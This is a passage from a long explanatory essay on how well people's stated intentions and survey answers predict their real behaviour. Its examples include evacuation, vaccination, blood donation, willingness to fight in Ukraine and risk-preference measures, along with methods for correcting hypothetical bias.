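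This answer is much harder to check than the hunters' answers, which researchers could test by posting real cheques. Researchers can't ethically add to people's risk of death for an experiment, and a 1 in 100,000 reduction is too small for people to tell whether they received it. They can look at what people pay for safer cars or demand in wages for dangerous jobs, but a safer car may also be more comfortable, and workers may not know how dangerous a job is.

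Instead, researchers can test whether the answers are consistent with one another. Suppose someone with wealth w has a probability p of dying this year, gets satisfaction u(w) from being alive and none from being dead. The most they should pay, v, to reduce the risk by Δ satisfies

$$(1-p+\Delta)\,u(w-v) = (1-p)\,u(w)$$

When Δ and v are small, this gives approximately

$$v \approx \Delta \cdot \frac{u(w)}{(1-p)\,u'(w)}$$

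where u′(w) is the value of an extra dollar. The fraction is the same whether the measure lowers the risk by 1 or 2 in 100,000, so twice the reduction should be worth about twice the money. If people would pay $50 for the first and only $60 for the second, the value of a statistical life falls from $5 million to $3 million because of a detail in the question. Stated payments often fail this test. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed such surveys in 1999 and found that answers were not nearly sensitive enough to the size of the risk.

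This test checks whether survey answers show the right effect of a change. It doesn't check whether their level is right, so someone who exaggerated every payment threefold would still pass.

Health researchers use a less demanding version with larger risks. In *Incentives in Surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2019), people imagined living in poor health and chose whether to have a treatment that would either cure them or kill them immediately. The chance of a cure ranged from 15% to 90%, and each person answered three of six such questions. More people chose the treatment when the chance of a cure was higher, and 402 of 435 people answered consistently, never accepting worse odds while refusing better ones. That rules out widespread random clicking but not much more, because someone who refused every treatment would also count as consistent.

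One experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe compared hypothetical and real responses to a mild health risk by giving people information about food additives. Information about health risks affected choices more when the purchase was hypothetical, while information about taste mattered more when people had to buy the food and eat it. So a survey can overstate how much a warning will change behaviour. With Holt and Laury's large gambles, by contrast, people understated how cautious they would be with real money.

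### Ways of making answers more truthful

In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues examined 56 articles on correcting hypothetical bias in choice experiments. They found the methods effective overall, with some variation, and recommended that every such survey use at least one. But some of those articles compared a corrected survey only with an uncorrected one, not with real payments, so a method that lowers stated values would look successful even if the original values were accurate.

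Economists use "cheap talk" to mean warning respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and asking them not to. Crane reports that in the 2018 meta-analysis cheap talk reduced the gap between hypothetical and real spending by 41%. If people said they would pay $20 but really paid $10, a reduction of that size would lower the stated amount to about $16. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) found that the warning works better for public goods, when it is combined with a budget reminder or another correction, and when the real bias is larger. Penn and Hu suggest that some studies found no effect because there was little bias to remove.

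Researchers can also count only confident answers. After someone says yes, they ask how sure the person is, often on a scale of 10, and treat an unsure yes as a no. The 2018 meta-analysis found that this closed 99% of the gap. In the invented example of the icy roof, counting only people who rated their willingness at 8 or more would have picked out exactly the four who climbed.

That example also shows that the method's predictions depend too much on the choice of cut-off. A cut-off of 7 would have predicted 60% instead of 40%, and a cut-off of 9 would have predicted 30%. A researcher who already knows the real result can choose a cut-off that removes almost any overstatement, so the 99% is weak evidence of how well the method works when the real result is unknown. Penn and Hu returned to the method in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (2023).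 They found it more effective than cheap talk, with strong evidence that it can correct the bias completely or even overcorrect it. The method can also only change a yes to a no, so it would have made the transport surveys less accurate.

Before seeing the questions, respondents promise, sometimes in writing, to answer honestly. This oath relies on people's wish to keep their word. In a 2013 experiment by Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues, people who swore on their honour made fewer very high bids to protect dolphins, and fewer bids of zero. Haghani and colleagues reviewed oaths among other methods, but there is no pooled figure for oaths to compare with the 41% for cheap talk.

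Telling people that the survey may affect a real decision, which economists call consequentiality, gives them a reason to answer carefully. In the 2018 meta-analysis, it reduced the gap by 95%. That estimate probably rests on few studies, since only 17 of the 463 comparisons in Atozou and colleagues' dataset used the method, compared with 79 for cheap talk. According to a 2012 study cited by Haghani and colleagues, people can be expected to answer truthfully if they think they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Researchers can check this by asking respondents afterwards whether they believed the survey would matter. But someone who wants a park and expects others to pay for it has a reason to exaggerate, and another experiment in Haghani and colleagues' review found people misrepresenting their preferences to sway the result. The survey therefore also has to convince people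 that they would have to help pay for the park.

Asking people what others would do is meant to remove the temptation to make themselves look good, but it measures their beliefs about others, which can be wrong in either direction. Students overestimated how many classmates would mime for money, while people in the climate game underestimated how many would cooperate.

### Paying for answers nobody can check

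The psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way of rewarding honesty in 2004 that doesn't require knowing the truth. His "Bayesian truth serum" asks people for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. It pays them for accurate predictions, plus a bonus if their own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. The bonus for answer k is based on

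$$\ln\left(\frac{x_k}{\bar{y}_k}\right)$$

where x is the share of people who gave that answer and ȳ is the average prediction of that share (a geometric average). Suppose 60% of people say they would press blue when the average prediction was 50%. Everyone who said blue scores ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and everyone who said red scores ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22.

People have a financial reason to answer honestly because they treat their own inclinations as evidence about others. Someone who would really press red will tend to think red is more common than blue voters realise, so they should expect more people to answer "red" than predicted. If everyone else answers honestly, they expect to earn the most by answering honestly too.

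Baillon and colleagues tested this online with 864 Americans, who answered questions about their emotions and health and said which language terms they recognised, some of which were fake. Participants earned $2.58 on average, either as a flat fee or as payments between $1.29 and $3.87 that depended on the truth serum. With ordinary questions, the payments had no detectable effect. People claimed to recognise 32% of the fake terms. Paying for honesty didn't reduce that share or change how people answered the questions about a treatment that might kill them.

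The payments did help when the survey was badly designed. When the researchers filled in some answers in advance, people's choices shifted towards those answers by about eight percentage points without the payments and five with them. The improvement came from the questions about emotions, where paid people put in more effort, and not from the health questions. In an earlier study, psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the truth serum was used to reward them, so the method may be most useful when people have something to hide.

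Few people could work out why honesty pays under this scheme. Baillon and colleagues told participants that it rewarded truth-telling, that an MIT professor had invented it and that *Science* had published it, so any effect may come partly from trust in the researchers. Even a perfect version of the scheme would reward people for reporting what they believe, so a student who sincerely but wrongly thinks they would dance in front of a class would earn as much for saying so as one who is right.

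### What an online poll could use

A poll on X allows up to four options, so Urban could have asked about confidence by offering "blue, certain", "blue, probably", "red, probably" and "red, certain". He could also have asked people to promise an honest answer, though nobody would know who had taken the promise seriously. A second poll asking voters what others would choose would at least have shown whether they expected blue to win. The truth serum requires each person's answer and prediction together, and a way to pay them, so it would suit a survey company better than a social media account. A council planning a park could truthfully tell people that the result might affect its decision, but Urban could not have said this about the button puzzle.

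A warning would be easy to add to the button poll, but its effect would be hard to interpret. "Many people who say blue would really press red" is meant to make people answer more honestly, but people who read it also learn that blue is likely to lose, which is a good reason for an honest person to choose red. A warning in a survey about the price of a steak doesn't have this side effect, because what other people would really pay doesn't change what the steak is worth to you.

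Confidence ratings would be the most useful addition, but no real vote exists to show how sure blue voters must be before they are counted as blue. If slightly more than a third of the blue voters in YouGov's red and blue poll had been unsure, counting them as red would have turned a large blue majority into a minority. Researchers could look for a cut-off by asking people how sure they are before they play the button game for money, then seeing who takes the risk. They would still have to assume that the same level of confidence predicts choices equally well when people might lose their lives and when they might lose a pound.

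## What people say they will do in danger, and what they then do

Some surveys ask people whether they will leave home before a hurricane, take a new vaccine or give blood, and researchers can sometimes check later whether they did.

They can do this by interviewing the same people before and after the event and matching each person's answer with what that person did. Or they can compare the total in a poll with a total that someone counts later, often from different people. Comparing totals is cheaper, but two totals can match by accident. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people on a coast whether they would leave if a storm came, and then a storm comes:

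| | Left | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would leave | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Said they would stay | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The poll correctly predicted that 40 people would leave, but people who had said they would stay were twice as likely to leave as people who had said they would leave.

### Leaving before a hurricane

Kang, Lindell and Prater (2007) compared what 51 people had expected to do in a hurricane with what they did when Hurricane Lili threatened them. According to *Evacuation from Natural Disasters*, a review of 83 papers by Thompson, Garfin and Silver (2017), 68% acted as they had expected, including 65% of evacuees and 80% of people who stayed.

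If "evacuees" means people who really left, those percentages average out at 68% only if about four in five of the 51 people left. A guess that everybody would leave would therefore have been right more often than people's own predictions. Their predictions still contained some information, because by the same arithmetic about 27 of the 29 people who had expected to leave and 14 of the 22 who had expected to stay ended up leaving. Most of the errors came from people who left after saying they wouldn't.

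Thompson and colleagues think it is too early to conclude that expectations predict evacuation, because only a quarter of the people the researchers approached answered the first survey, and a third of those dropped out before the second. They also cite a study in which 70% of people made the same choice in Hurricane Katrina in 2005 as they had in Hurricane Ivan a year earlier. People's past choices may predict what they do about as well as their stated expectations, although the two studies covered different storms and different people.

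A larger comparison, which the review doesn't mention, comes from North Carolina. In January 1999, a few months after Hurricane Bonnie, interviewers for *Environmental Risk and Averting Behavior* (Whitehead, 2003) telephoned households in the state's coastal counties. They described an approaching hurricane, with a strength chosen at random from category 1 (the weakest) to category 5, and asked whether people would leave if forecasters announced a hurricane watch. If people said no, the interviewers asked whether they would leave under a voluntary evacuation order and, if they said no again, under a mandatory one.

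Two real hurricanes, Dennis and Floyd, threatened the same coast later that year. The interviewers called back and got complete answers from 490 of the households.

| Storm | Prediction from survey answers | Left home |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis, category 1 | 22% | 14% |
| Floyd, if treated as category 3 | 31% | 34% |
| Floyd, if treated as category 4 | 48% | 34% |

Floyd approached as a category 4 storm and weakened to a category 3, so the prediction for either category is defensible. Whitehead also tried treating Floyd as halfway between the two and correcting for people's tendency to overstate, which gave a prediction of 31%. But Whitehead acknowledges that a good correction is easier to find when you already know what people actually did.

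The survey correctly predicted that a larger share of people would leave for Floyd than for Dennis. The share rose by 20 percentage points, and the survey answers implied a rise of either 9 or 26 points, depending on how we classify Floyd. Whitehead compares only totals, so the results don't show whether the households that said they would leave were the ones that left. The second survey also missed some of the people readiest to leave. Of the households that interviewers could not reach again, 31% had left for Bonnie, compared with 22% of those they reached.

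Other predictions have failed badly. In 1997 Ruch and Schumann predicted that 89% of people in the Texas area they studied would evacuate, but only 29% did when Hurricane Bret struck in 1999. Bret came ashore in a thinly populated county and may have seemed less threatening than the hurricane people had imagined, which could explain some of the error. In *Imagining Worse than Reality*, Reinhardt compared people who imagined a hurricane with people who had lived through one, and found stronger reactions to the imaginary storms. People were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

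People can also misjudge the danger they are in when a real storm approaches. According to an article on PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, over 1,600 people in Florida answered researchers' questions during the two and a half days before Hurricane Irma came ashore, and the researchers followed up four to six weeks afterwards. In a preliminary analysis, the strongest predictor of who left was how much danger people thought they were in. Some people also seemed to be mistaken about whether officials had ordered them to evacuate. Someone who stays because they misunderstood an order may still have predicted correctly how they would respond to an order they understood.

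Emergency planners may have more use for hypothetical answers that show what makes people leave. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) pooled 38 studies of real hurricanes and 11 of imaginary ones. For 10 of 17 variables, the link with evacuation was about equally strong in both kinds of study. That is encouraging, but a planner with only a hypothetical survey wouldn't know whether a particular variable was one of the ten. Most of these links also come from comparing different households, so they don't necessarily show what causes people to leave.

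### Getting a COVID-19 vaccine

In February 2021, Maciuszek, Polak and Stasiuk asked a representative sample of 918 Polish people whether they intended to get the COVID-19 vaccine (*Declared Intention (Not) to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19, and Actual Behavior*, 2022). In August they asked the same people whether they had got it. Many who had been undecided or opposed had changed their minds.

A study with a similar title, *Declared Intention to Vaccinate against COVID-19 and Actual Vaccination*, breaks down what people later did by their original answer:

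| Original answer | Got the vaccine | Undecided later | Decided against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 96.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Unsure | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| No | 22% | 20% | 58% |

Almost everyone who said yes got vaccinated, but so did more than a fifth of those who said no. The study also cites one by Wang and colleagues in which over half of those who said no later got the vaccine. Counting only the yes answers would therefore have underestimated vaccinations, whereas surveys about good deeds usually overestimate how many people will do them.

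The people who said no may have predicted correctly what they would do in the circumstances they knew about. But by the time they had to decide, they could have seen friends take the vaccine safely, or found that they needed it to travel. Some people may also have falsely claimed to have had the vaccine, since Maciuszek and colleagues, at least, relied on what people told them.

People who are certain of their answers seem less likely to change them. *Social Patterning and Stability of Intention to Accept a COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that, of 904 people in Scotland who said they would definitely accept a vaccine, 97% still intended to when asked again, compared with 83% of the 498 who had said "probably". Of the 301 who had been unsure, 37.5% had moved to accepting. This fits the finding that counting only confident answers makes surveys about payments more accurate, although the Scottish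 study compares one stated intention with another rather than with what people did.

Intentions had no visible effect when people couldn't act on them. *Longitudinal changes in COVID-19 vaccination intent among South African adults* followed nearly 5,000 people between two survey rounds in early 2021, when South Africa had only just begun giving out vaccines. By the second round, 1.7% of those who had been willing and 1.8% of those who had been hesitant had received a vaccine. These figures don't show whether the willing people meant what they said, because hardly anyone could get a dose.

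The first in a series of telephone surveys in Poland implied a vaccine uptake only two points higher than the level found in the second. *Willingness to vaccinate among adults, and factors associated with vaccine acceptance* reports that 9,317 of about 25,200 people in the first round had already had the vaccine, and that 73% of the rest were willing to have it. Together, these two groups made up 83% of the first-round sample, and by the second round 81% of everyone surveyed had been vaccinated. Comparing the 73% directly with the 81% would wrongly suggest that the first survey underestimated uptake by eight points, because the 73% leaves out people who were already vaccinated.

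Even this close match is partly luck. Between the third and fourth rounds, the share of respondents who said they were vaccinated fell from 85.5% to 80.7%. Since nobody can become unvaccinated, the fall must have come from changes in who took part or how they answered. Such changes can move the total by about five points, so we can't infer much from a two-point error about how well people predicted their own behaviour.

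### The study of blood donors

A LessWrong commenter cited *Stated versus revealed preferences* (de Corte, Cairns and Grieve, 2021) to support the prediction that nearly everyone would press red. Everyone in the study was already a blood donor, and the question was how many times a year they would give. The commenter wrongly described it as comparing how many people say they would give blood with how many do.

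De Corte and colleagues asked donors to England's blood service how often they would give blood under different possible changes to the service, such as longer opening hours or a health report after each donation. They used the answers to estimate how often each person would donate under the existing service, then compared this with the number of times that person had donated in the previous 12 months.

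In a pilot survey of 1,211 donors, the answers implied 3.2 donations a year for men and 2.6 for women, 41% and 30% higher than the donors' records. The researchers then revised the scenarios, partly to account for how often appointments were available, and surveyed almost 24,000 more donors. This time men overstated by 34% and women by 16%.

Some of these donors had probably turned up as often as they said they would, but staff check donors' health before taking blood and send some home, most often because their haemoglobin is low. De Corte and colleagues estimated that these refusals explained 29% of the remaining gap for men and 86% for women. After accounting for them, men still overstated how often they would donate by about half a donation a year, or roughly a quarter, and women by 0.04 of a donation.

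The gap is also not a pure measure of broken intentions, because the donations all took place before the survey. De Corte and colleagues argue that existing donors give at a fairly steady rate from year to year, so last year's record is a reasonable substitute for next year's. The people who answered also tended to be older and to give more often than other donors, so the results may not apply to less committed donors.

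The blood donors had all given blood, and in the main survey they exaggerated how often by a third or less. The study therefore supports the commenter's general point that people exaggerate their generosity, but it gives little support to the prediction about the buttons, which would require nearly all blue voters to switch.

The gap between intending to give blood and giving it might be much larger among people who have never donated, and fear could be part of the reason. In *I intend to donate but*, a study of donors and non-donors in the UK, non-donors who had intended to give blood said that anxiety and practical difficulties had stopped them.

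### Obstacles and nerve

Practical obstacles can stop people from doing what they said they would, even if they judged their own courage correctly. A blood donor's haemoglobin may be too low, or a country may have too few vaccine doses. But the students who promised to tell their class a funny story and then backed out faced no such obstacle and had overestimated their courage.

One way to test whether obstacles or fear keep people from doing what they said they would is to remove the obstacles. Suppose 100 people say they intend to give blood and only 20 do. A blood service could then take a similar group, choose half at random, send a mobile clinic to their workplaces, and arrange time off for them to donate. If 70% of that half gave blood and 20% of the others did, obstacles would explain most of the gap between intending to donate and donating. The 30% who still didn't donate might include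 people who were afraid, although some might have changed their minds.

Thompson and colleagues report that households with pets or disabled members are less likely to evacuate, and that some pet owners had no carrier for their animals. In the studies they reviewed, Black Americans expressed a stronger intention than other groups to leave in a future disaster, but were less likely to leave in a real one. Before attributing this gap to insincerity, researchers would need to check who had a car, money for a hotel or somewhere to stay.

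Fear can also push people to do what they said they would. People who grow more frightened as a hurricane approaches have more reason to leave, and people who grow more frightened of a virus have more reason to get vaccinated. But fear of needles is a reason to avoid both vaccination and giving blood, and in the button vote, fear for oneself is a reason to choose red. The vaccine protected the person who took it, so the fact that 96.5% of willing people got theirs doesn't show that blue voters would follow through as reliably.

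Psychologists would expect people to carry out an intention more reliably if the act is familiar, the delay is short, they have a clear plan and little stands in their way. The evidence here for the first three is mixed. The people in de Corte and colleagues' survey were thoroughly familiar with blood donation, yet they overstated how often they gave. Familiarity probably helps people predict whether they will do something more than how often. A short delay can't help much if people face the frightening part at the end of it. Most of the students who had volunteered to tell a story backed out after only five days, whereas Poles who intended to get vaccinated often had months and seldom changed their minds.

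Thompson and colleagues found that nobody had tested whether having an evacuation plan predicts who leaves. Many people don't have one. In North Carolina, only 46% of households had a plan after Hurricane Bonnie. In areas at risk of bushfires, 68% of residents intended to put off deciding whether to defend their homes or leave, according to the International Association of Wildland Fire's article *Defend or evacuate I'll decide later*. The figure was almost the same five months later, after the fire season. If a pollster had made these people choose between "defend" and "leave", most would have given an answer they had no settled intention of acting on.

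The evidence that obstacles matter is clearer, both from South Africa's shortage of vaccines and from the health checks on blood donors.

### Fighting for one's country

War is closer to the button puzzle than any of these cases is, because people who fight risk their lives for others and their chances depend on how many join them. Pollsters regularly ask whether people would fight for their country. In a 2014 survey by WIN/Gallup International, a network of polling companies, 62% of Ukrainians said they would.

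More specific questions produced lower figures. In December 2021, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked Ukrainians what they would do if Russian forces entered their own town or village. About 33% said they would put up armed resistance, and about 22% said they would join in civil resistance, such as demonstrations. By early February 2022, 37% said they would put up armed resistance. Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February, and within days about 80% of respondents told the Ukrainian polling company Rating that they were ready to defend the country with weapons.

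Willingness to fight apparently didn't collapse when the threat became real, and may have risen sharply. This suggests that people don't always abandon their brave answers once they are in danger. But the questions differed, and the 80% is still a stated preference. Once their country was under attack, people may also have found it much harder to tell an interviewer that they wouldn't fight.

Far fewer people took up arms than had said they would. In December, a third of Ukrainian adults, or roughly ten million people, had said they would resist with weapons. In early March, Ukraine's defence minister said that about 100,000 people had joined the Territorial Defence Forces, the country's main force of local volunteers. That is about one for every hundred who had said they would resist with weapons. But the December question was about an attack on the person's own town, and Russian troops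 never reached most towns. Some recruiting offices also had more volunteers than they could take. So the gap doesn't show that the rest lost their nerve.

Later figures are even harder to use. By that summer, officials put the number of people in the armed forces, police and border guard at about a million, but this included professionals already serving before the invasion and people the state had called up. Ukraine ordered a general mobilisation on the first day and barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country. Conscription penalises refusal, so someone who told a pollster they wouldn't fight may end up at the front, and their service doesn't show that they misjudged their own courage.

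A fair test would follow the same people from before a war, then record who volunteered before the state could call them up. It would also separate those who had a chance to fight from those who lived far from the front, were too old or ill to serve, or were turned away because the recruiting office was full. Comparing the totals can't do this, so we can't tell from Ukraine how many of the people who promise to risk their lives will do it.

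## Risk questions as predictors of who takes risks

Researchers can't easily compare people's answers with how they act in a war, but they have often made this comparison for everyday risks such as smoking and investing. In many of these surveys, researchers ask people to describe themselves rather than respond to an imaginary situation.

The best-known question of this kind comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households since 1984. The question asks "are you generally a person who is fully prepared to take risks" or someone who tries to avoid them. People answer on a scale from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). Almost 22,000 people answered in 2004. The most common answer was 5, and about 7% chose 0.

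### Self-ratings compared with behaviour

The question mentions no odds or stakes. *Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009), a working paper that became a journal article in 2011, tested whether the answers predict choices about real money. Interviewers asked another 450 people the question at home. More than 20 minutes later, they offered each person 20 choices between a safe sum and a coin flip for €300. The safe sum rose from nothing to €190 in steps of €10, and each person had a one in seven chance of being paid according to one of their choices.

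On average, people who rated themselves one point higher on the scale kept choosing the coin flip until the safe sum was about €6 larger. (The published estimate is 0.61, which makes sense only if it counts steps of €10.) Chance doesn't plausibly explain this difference, but people who gave the same answer still varied a lot in when they switched to the safe sum, with a standard deviation of about €65. These figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.23 between self-ratings and choices, where 0 would mean that the ratings didn't help predict the choices and 1 that they predicted them perfectly.

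The researchers also used the large survey, which had asked people about their lives. The table shows how much more common each behaviour was among people who were one standard deviation more willing to take risks (about 2.4 points on the general question), after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and income. The last column uses questions about risk in one area of life.

| Behaviour | Share of people | General question | Question about the matching area |
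|---|---|---|---|
| Household owns shares | 34% | +2.9 points | +11.7 points (money) |
| Plays sport at least monthly | 66% | +6.1 points | +14.3 points (sport and leisure) |
| Self-employed | 8% | +2.4 points | +3.6 points (career) |
| Smokes | 29% | +3.7 points | +6.0 points (health) |

The general question predicted all four behaviours, but the question about the matching area always predicted better. Questions about other areas did not always predict behaviour. For example, people's stated willingness to take risks with money had no detectable connection with whether they smoked.

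Some of these effects are large across a group. People one standard deviation more willing to take career risks were 43% more likely to be self-employed. But the answers help little in judging one person. Someone of average age and income has an estimated 29% chance of being a smoker, which rises to 33% if they score one standard deviation above average on the general question.

The survey also asked people how much of an imaginary €100,000 they would put into an investment that was equally likely to double or to lose half its value. Dohmen and colleagues found that the answers predicted who owned shares but not who smoked or was self-employed. Neither question involved real money, but the one that asked people to describe themselves predicted a wider range of behaviour.

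### Questionnaires compared with tasks

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36, who each spent a day in a laboratory in Basel or Berlin. They filled in questionnaires about their attitudes to risk and reported risky habits such as drinking, smoking and gambling. They also did eight tasks, seven of them for money. In one, they pumped up a virtual balloon that earned more with each pump but could burst. The study had 39 measures in all, and 109 of the participants repeated them six months later.

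| Average correlation | Questionnaires | Tasks | Risky habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| With other measures of the same kind | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| With risky habits | 0.13 | 0.03 | – |
| With the same measure six months later | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

People who seemed bold in one task were hardly more likely to seem bold in another. Their average ranks across the tasks looked almost the same as if each task had ranked people at random. The questionnaires agreed with one another better, though far from perfectly. The researchers could extract a general tendency to take risks from the whole set of measures, but it showed up mainly in the questionnaires and habits and hardly at all in the tasks. People's scores on this tendency were very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months.

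*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* covers a much larger collection of data, with 358 measures of risk preference. Again, people's results on tasks changed more over time than their answers to questionnaires.

One possible reason that an unpaid question predicts behaviour better than a paid choice is that it draws on more of a person's experience. A paid task records what someone does on one afternoon, when they may be tired, misunderstand the rules or be reacting to a recent loss in the task. Someone answering a general question about risk can think back over years of driving, drinking, changing jobs and choosing holidays. Frey and colleagues suggest that people do answer by recalling such episodes. If so, the answer is a rough average of many real choices, most of which had consequences.

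### How noise shrinks a correlation

Suppose people's true boldness has a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.40 with how many risks they take in life. A task measures boldness but adds random noise, which also has a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation of the scores is then

$$\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14.1$$

The noise spreads out the scores but is unrelated to how people live, so the correlation falls to 0.40 × 10/14.1, or 0.28. If each person does four such tasks and the researcher averages the results, the standard deviation of the noise halves to 5 points. That of the scores falls to 11.2 points, and the correlation rises to 0.36.

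Someone who sums up a hundred remembered acts benefits from the same averaging, but averaging reduces only random errors. If a person remembers every act as braver than it was, recalling more of them won't correct the bias.

Measures of behaviour are noisy too. A measure's reliability is the correlation it would have with a repeat of itself, and the general rule is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

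We can use this rule to check how much of the tasks' poor performance comes from noise, taking the six-month correlations as rough reliabilities. If tasks and questionnaires both had a true correlation of 0.50 with risky habits, the tasks would show a correlation of 0.50 × √(0.46 × 0.65), or 0.27, and the questionnaires 0.33. Noise alone would therefore make the questionnaires' correlation about a fifth higher than the tasks'. In the real data it was four times as high, at 0.13 compared with 0.03. Most of the gap must have another cause, most likely that the tasks mainly measure something other than what leads people to smoke or gamble. When Frey and colleagues corrected their own correlations for noise, the gap between the tasks and the other measures remained.

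### Better measurement in the Netherlands

A Dutch team, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), tested this more directly in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*. In their study, 4,282 employees and self-employed people made several kinds of choices about money and rated their willingness to take risks. The researchers paid one participant in five for a choice, €77 on average. They took data on savings, investments, debt and self-employment from official registers rather than from participants' own reports.

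They also measured nearly everything twice. If the noise in the two measurements is unrelated, whatever the measurements have in common is free of noise. The researchers could therefore use each measurement to predict the other and relate only the predictable part to people's behaviour.

This correction made similar tasks agree much better, raising the correlations between three versions of a list of gambles from 0.29–0.45 to 0.60–0.88. But the tasks still weren't good predictors. The table shows the corrected results for people one standard deviation more willing to take risks.

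| Measure of willingness | Has investments | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Choices about money | +1 to 2 points | +1 to 2 points |
| General question | +5 points | +8 points |
| Question about the matching area | +11 points | +12 points |

The tasks may have predicted poorly because they confused people. Among the 1,114 people who made no mistakes and said the instructions were completely clear, those who made riskier choices on one list of gambles were 10 points more likely to have investments. The difference was 2 points in the full sample, and 13 points for the question about financial risk. But the main analysis adjusted for income and wealth, and the analysis of this smaller group doesn't appear to have done so, which could explain part of the increase. The tasks predicted the other behaviours only slightly better in this group than in the full sample.

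The largest possible prize was €186, which may also have been too small to bring out the caution people show with their savings or careers. Large real prizes made Holt and Laury's participants more cautious, but nobody seems to have tested whether choices for such prizes better predict who takes risks in everyday life.

Smaller studies have often found no connection. In a 2020 study by Gary Charness and three colleagues, 1,122 people in the Netherlands did one of several paid tasks and answered questions about their willingness to take risks. According to Bokern and colleagues, most of the measures predicted behaviour in other laboratory experiments, but neither the tasks nor the questions significantly predicted any of six financial and career behaviours that participants reported. Studies of 661 people in the UK and 760 in rural Thailand had mixed results, and no measure predicted more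 than a few behaviours.

Sample size probably explains much of this disagreement about the questions. Besides the large German and Dutch surveys, a study of 11,418 Swedish twins found that self-ratings predicted most of the behaviours it examined. If the true correlations are around 0.1, a study needs nearly 800 people to have a good chance of detecting one, and more if it divides them into groups. Sample size is a weaker explanation for the tasks, because they predicted little even among 4,282 people.

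### What the tasks may be missing

In the December lecture *Eliciting risk attitudes*, Crosetto (2025) presented a meta-analysis of risk tasks from experiments around the world. Different tasks gave inconsistent results, and so did the same task in different experiments. Correcting for measurement error helped only slightly. Crosetto advised researchers who only want to take account of people's risk attitudes to "probably just ask".

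One reason may be that economists and participants mean different things by risk. Economists usually mean how widely the possible payoffs are spread. But in a survey Crosetto cites of about 7,000 people, including some 2,500 traders, ratings of an investment's risk depended mostly on the chance of losing money. Participants can't lose their own money in most laboratory gambles, so some may not see the gambles as risky at all.

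The usual tasks may also measure only one kind of caution. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, tested 658 pupils aged 10 to 21 at four German schools for two others, prudence and temperance. For example, a coin flip might give you either 50 or 100 tokens. You must also accept a second bet that adds or takes away 20 tokens with equal probability, but you can choose whether it applies when you get 50 or when you get 100.

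| Second bet applies when you get | Four equally likely results |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30, 70, 100, 100 |
| 100 | 50, 50, 80, 120 |

Both options pay 75 on average, and the results are equally spread out by the usual statistical measure, the variance. Someone who dislikes only a wide spread would have no preference. A prudent person chooses the second option, because a loss hurts less when they have more. Temperance is a preference for keeping two such extra bets apart, so as not to face both in the same situation. If u is how much money is worth to someone, as in Bernoulli's theory, the three kinds of caution are

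$$\text{risk aversion} = -\frac{u''}{u'}, \qquad \text{prudence} = \frac{u'''}{u'}, \qquad \text{temperance} = -\frac{u''''}{u'}$$

The researchers estimated pupils' risk aversion, prudence and temperance from choices between safe sums and coin flips. Pupils who were one standard deviation more prudent scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on a scale of excessive smartphone use, while risk aversion had no detectable link to the score. More temperate pupils planned more cautiously, and more risk-averse pupils did more to prevent distant problems, for example by working for good grades to keep their options open.

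Schneider and Sutter argue that the general question often predicts behaviour because it picks up prudence and temperance as well as risk aversion. Pupils' answers did correlate at −0.27 with simple measures of both risk aversion and prudence. Once the researchers accounted for prudence and temperance, the answers no longer significantly predicted health-related behaviour, but they had barely predicted it before. Their association with smartphone use was 0.08 standard deviations, which was half as strong as prudence's and could be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that a paid task can sometimes predict behaviour better than the general question if it measures the relevant preference. The pupils reported their own behaviour, though, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with records of what people do.

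### Do people just describe their past?

A smoker may say they are willing to risk their health because they already smoke. If so, their answer is a result of their smoking, not a forecast of it. The sport question is especially open to this objection, since people who never play sport have no sporting risks to report. The German survey and the laboratory study in Basel and Berlin both measured attitudes and behaviour at about the same time, so they can't rule it out. In a 2018 review, Mata, Frey and colleagues noted a lack of research on whether risk preference predicts what happens to people later.

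The home visits in Germany provide some evidence against the objection. Few people have ever chosen between a safe €80 and a coin flip for €300, yet answers to the general question helped predict what participants chose. Dohmen and colleagues also cite a study by Marco Caliendo and others, in which people who rated themselves more willing to take risks were more likely to become entrepreneurs later. This is a real forecast because the ratings came first, although people who already planned to start a business may have rated themselves higher for that reason.

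Frey and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking, in which people's descriptions of themselves had a correlation of about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew them. Results on behavioural tasks had a correlation of about 0.1 with those descriptions by others. So, at least for this trait, self-descriptions reflect more than a wish to look good, but friends and relatives also judge people by what they have done in the past.

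The Dutch study comes closest to testing whether risk questions predict how people respond to a new danger, because it took place in May and June 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Participants said how closely they followed the advice to wash their hands and keep their distance. For each additional standard deviation of willingness to take health risks, they reported 0.29 standard deviations less distancing. They could not have based their risk ratings on earlier pandemics, but they had already lived with the virus for weeks, so some may have rated themselves as willing to take health risks because they were ignoring the advice.

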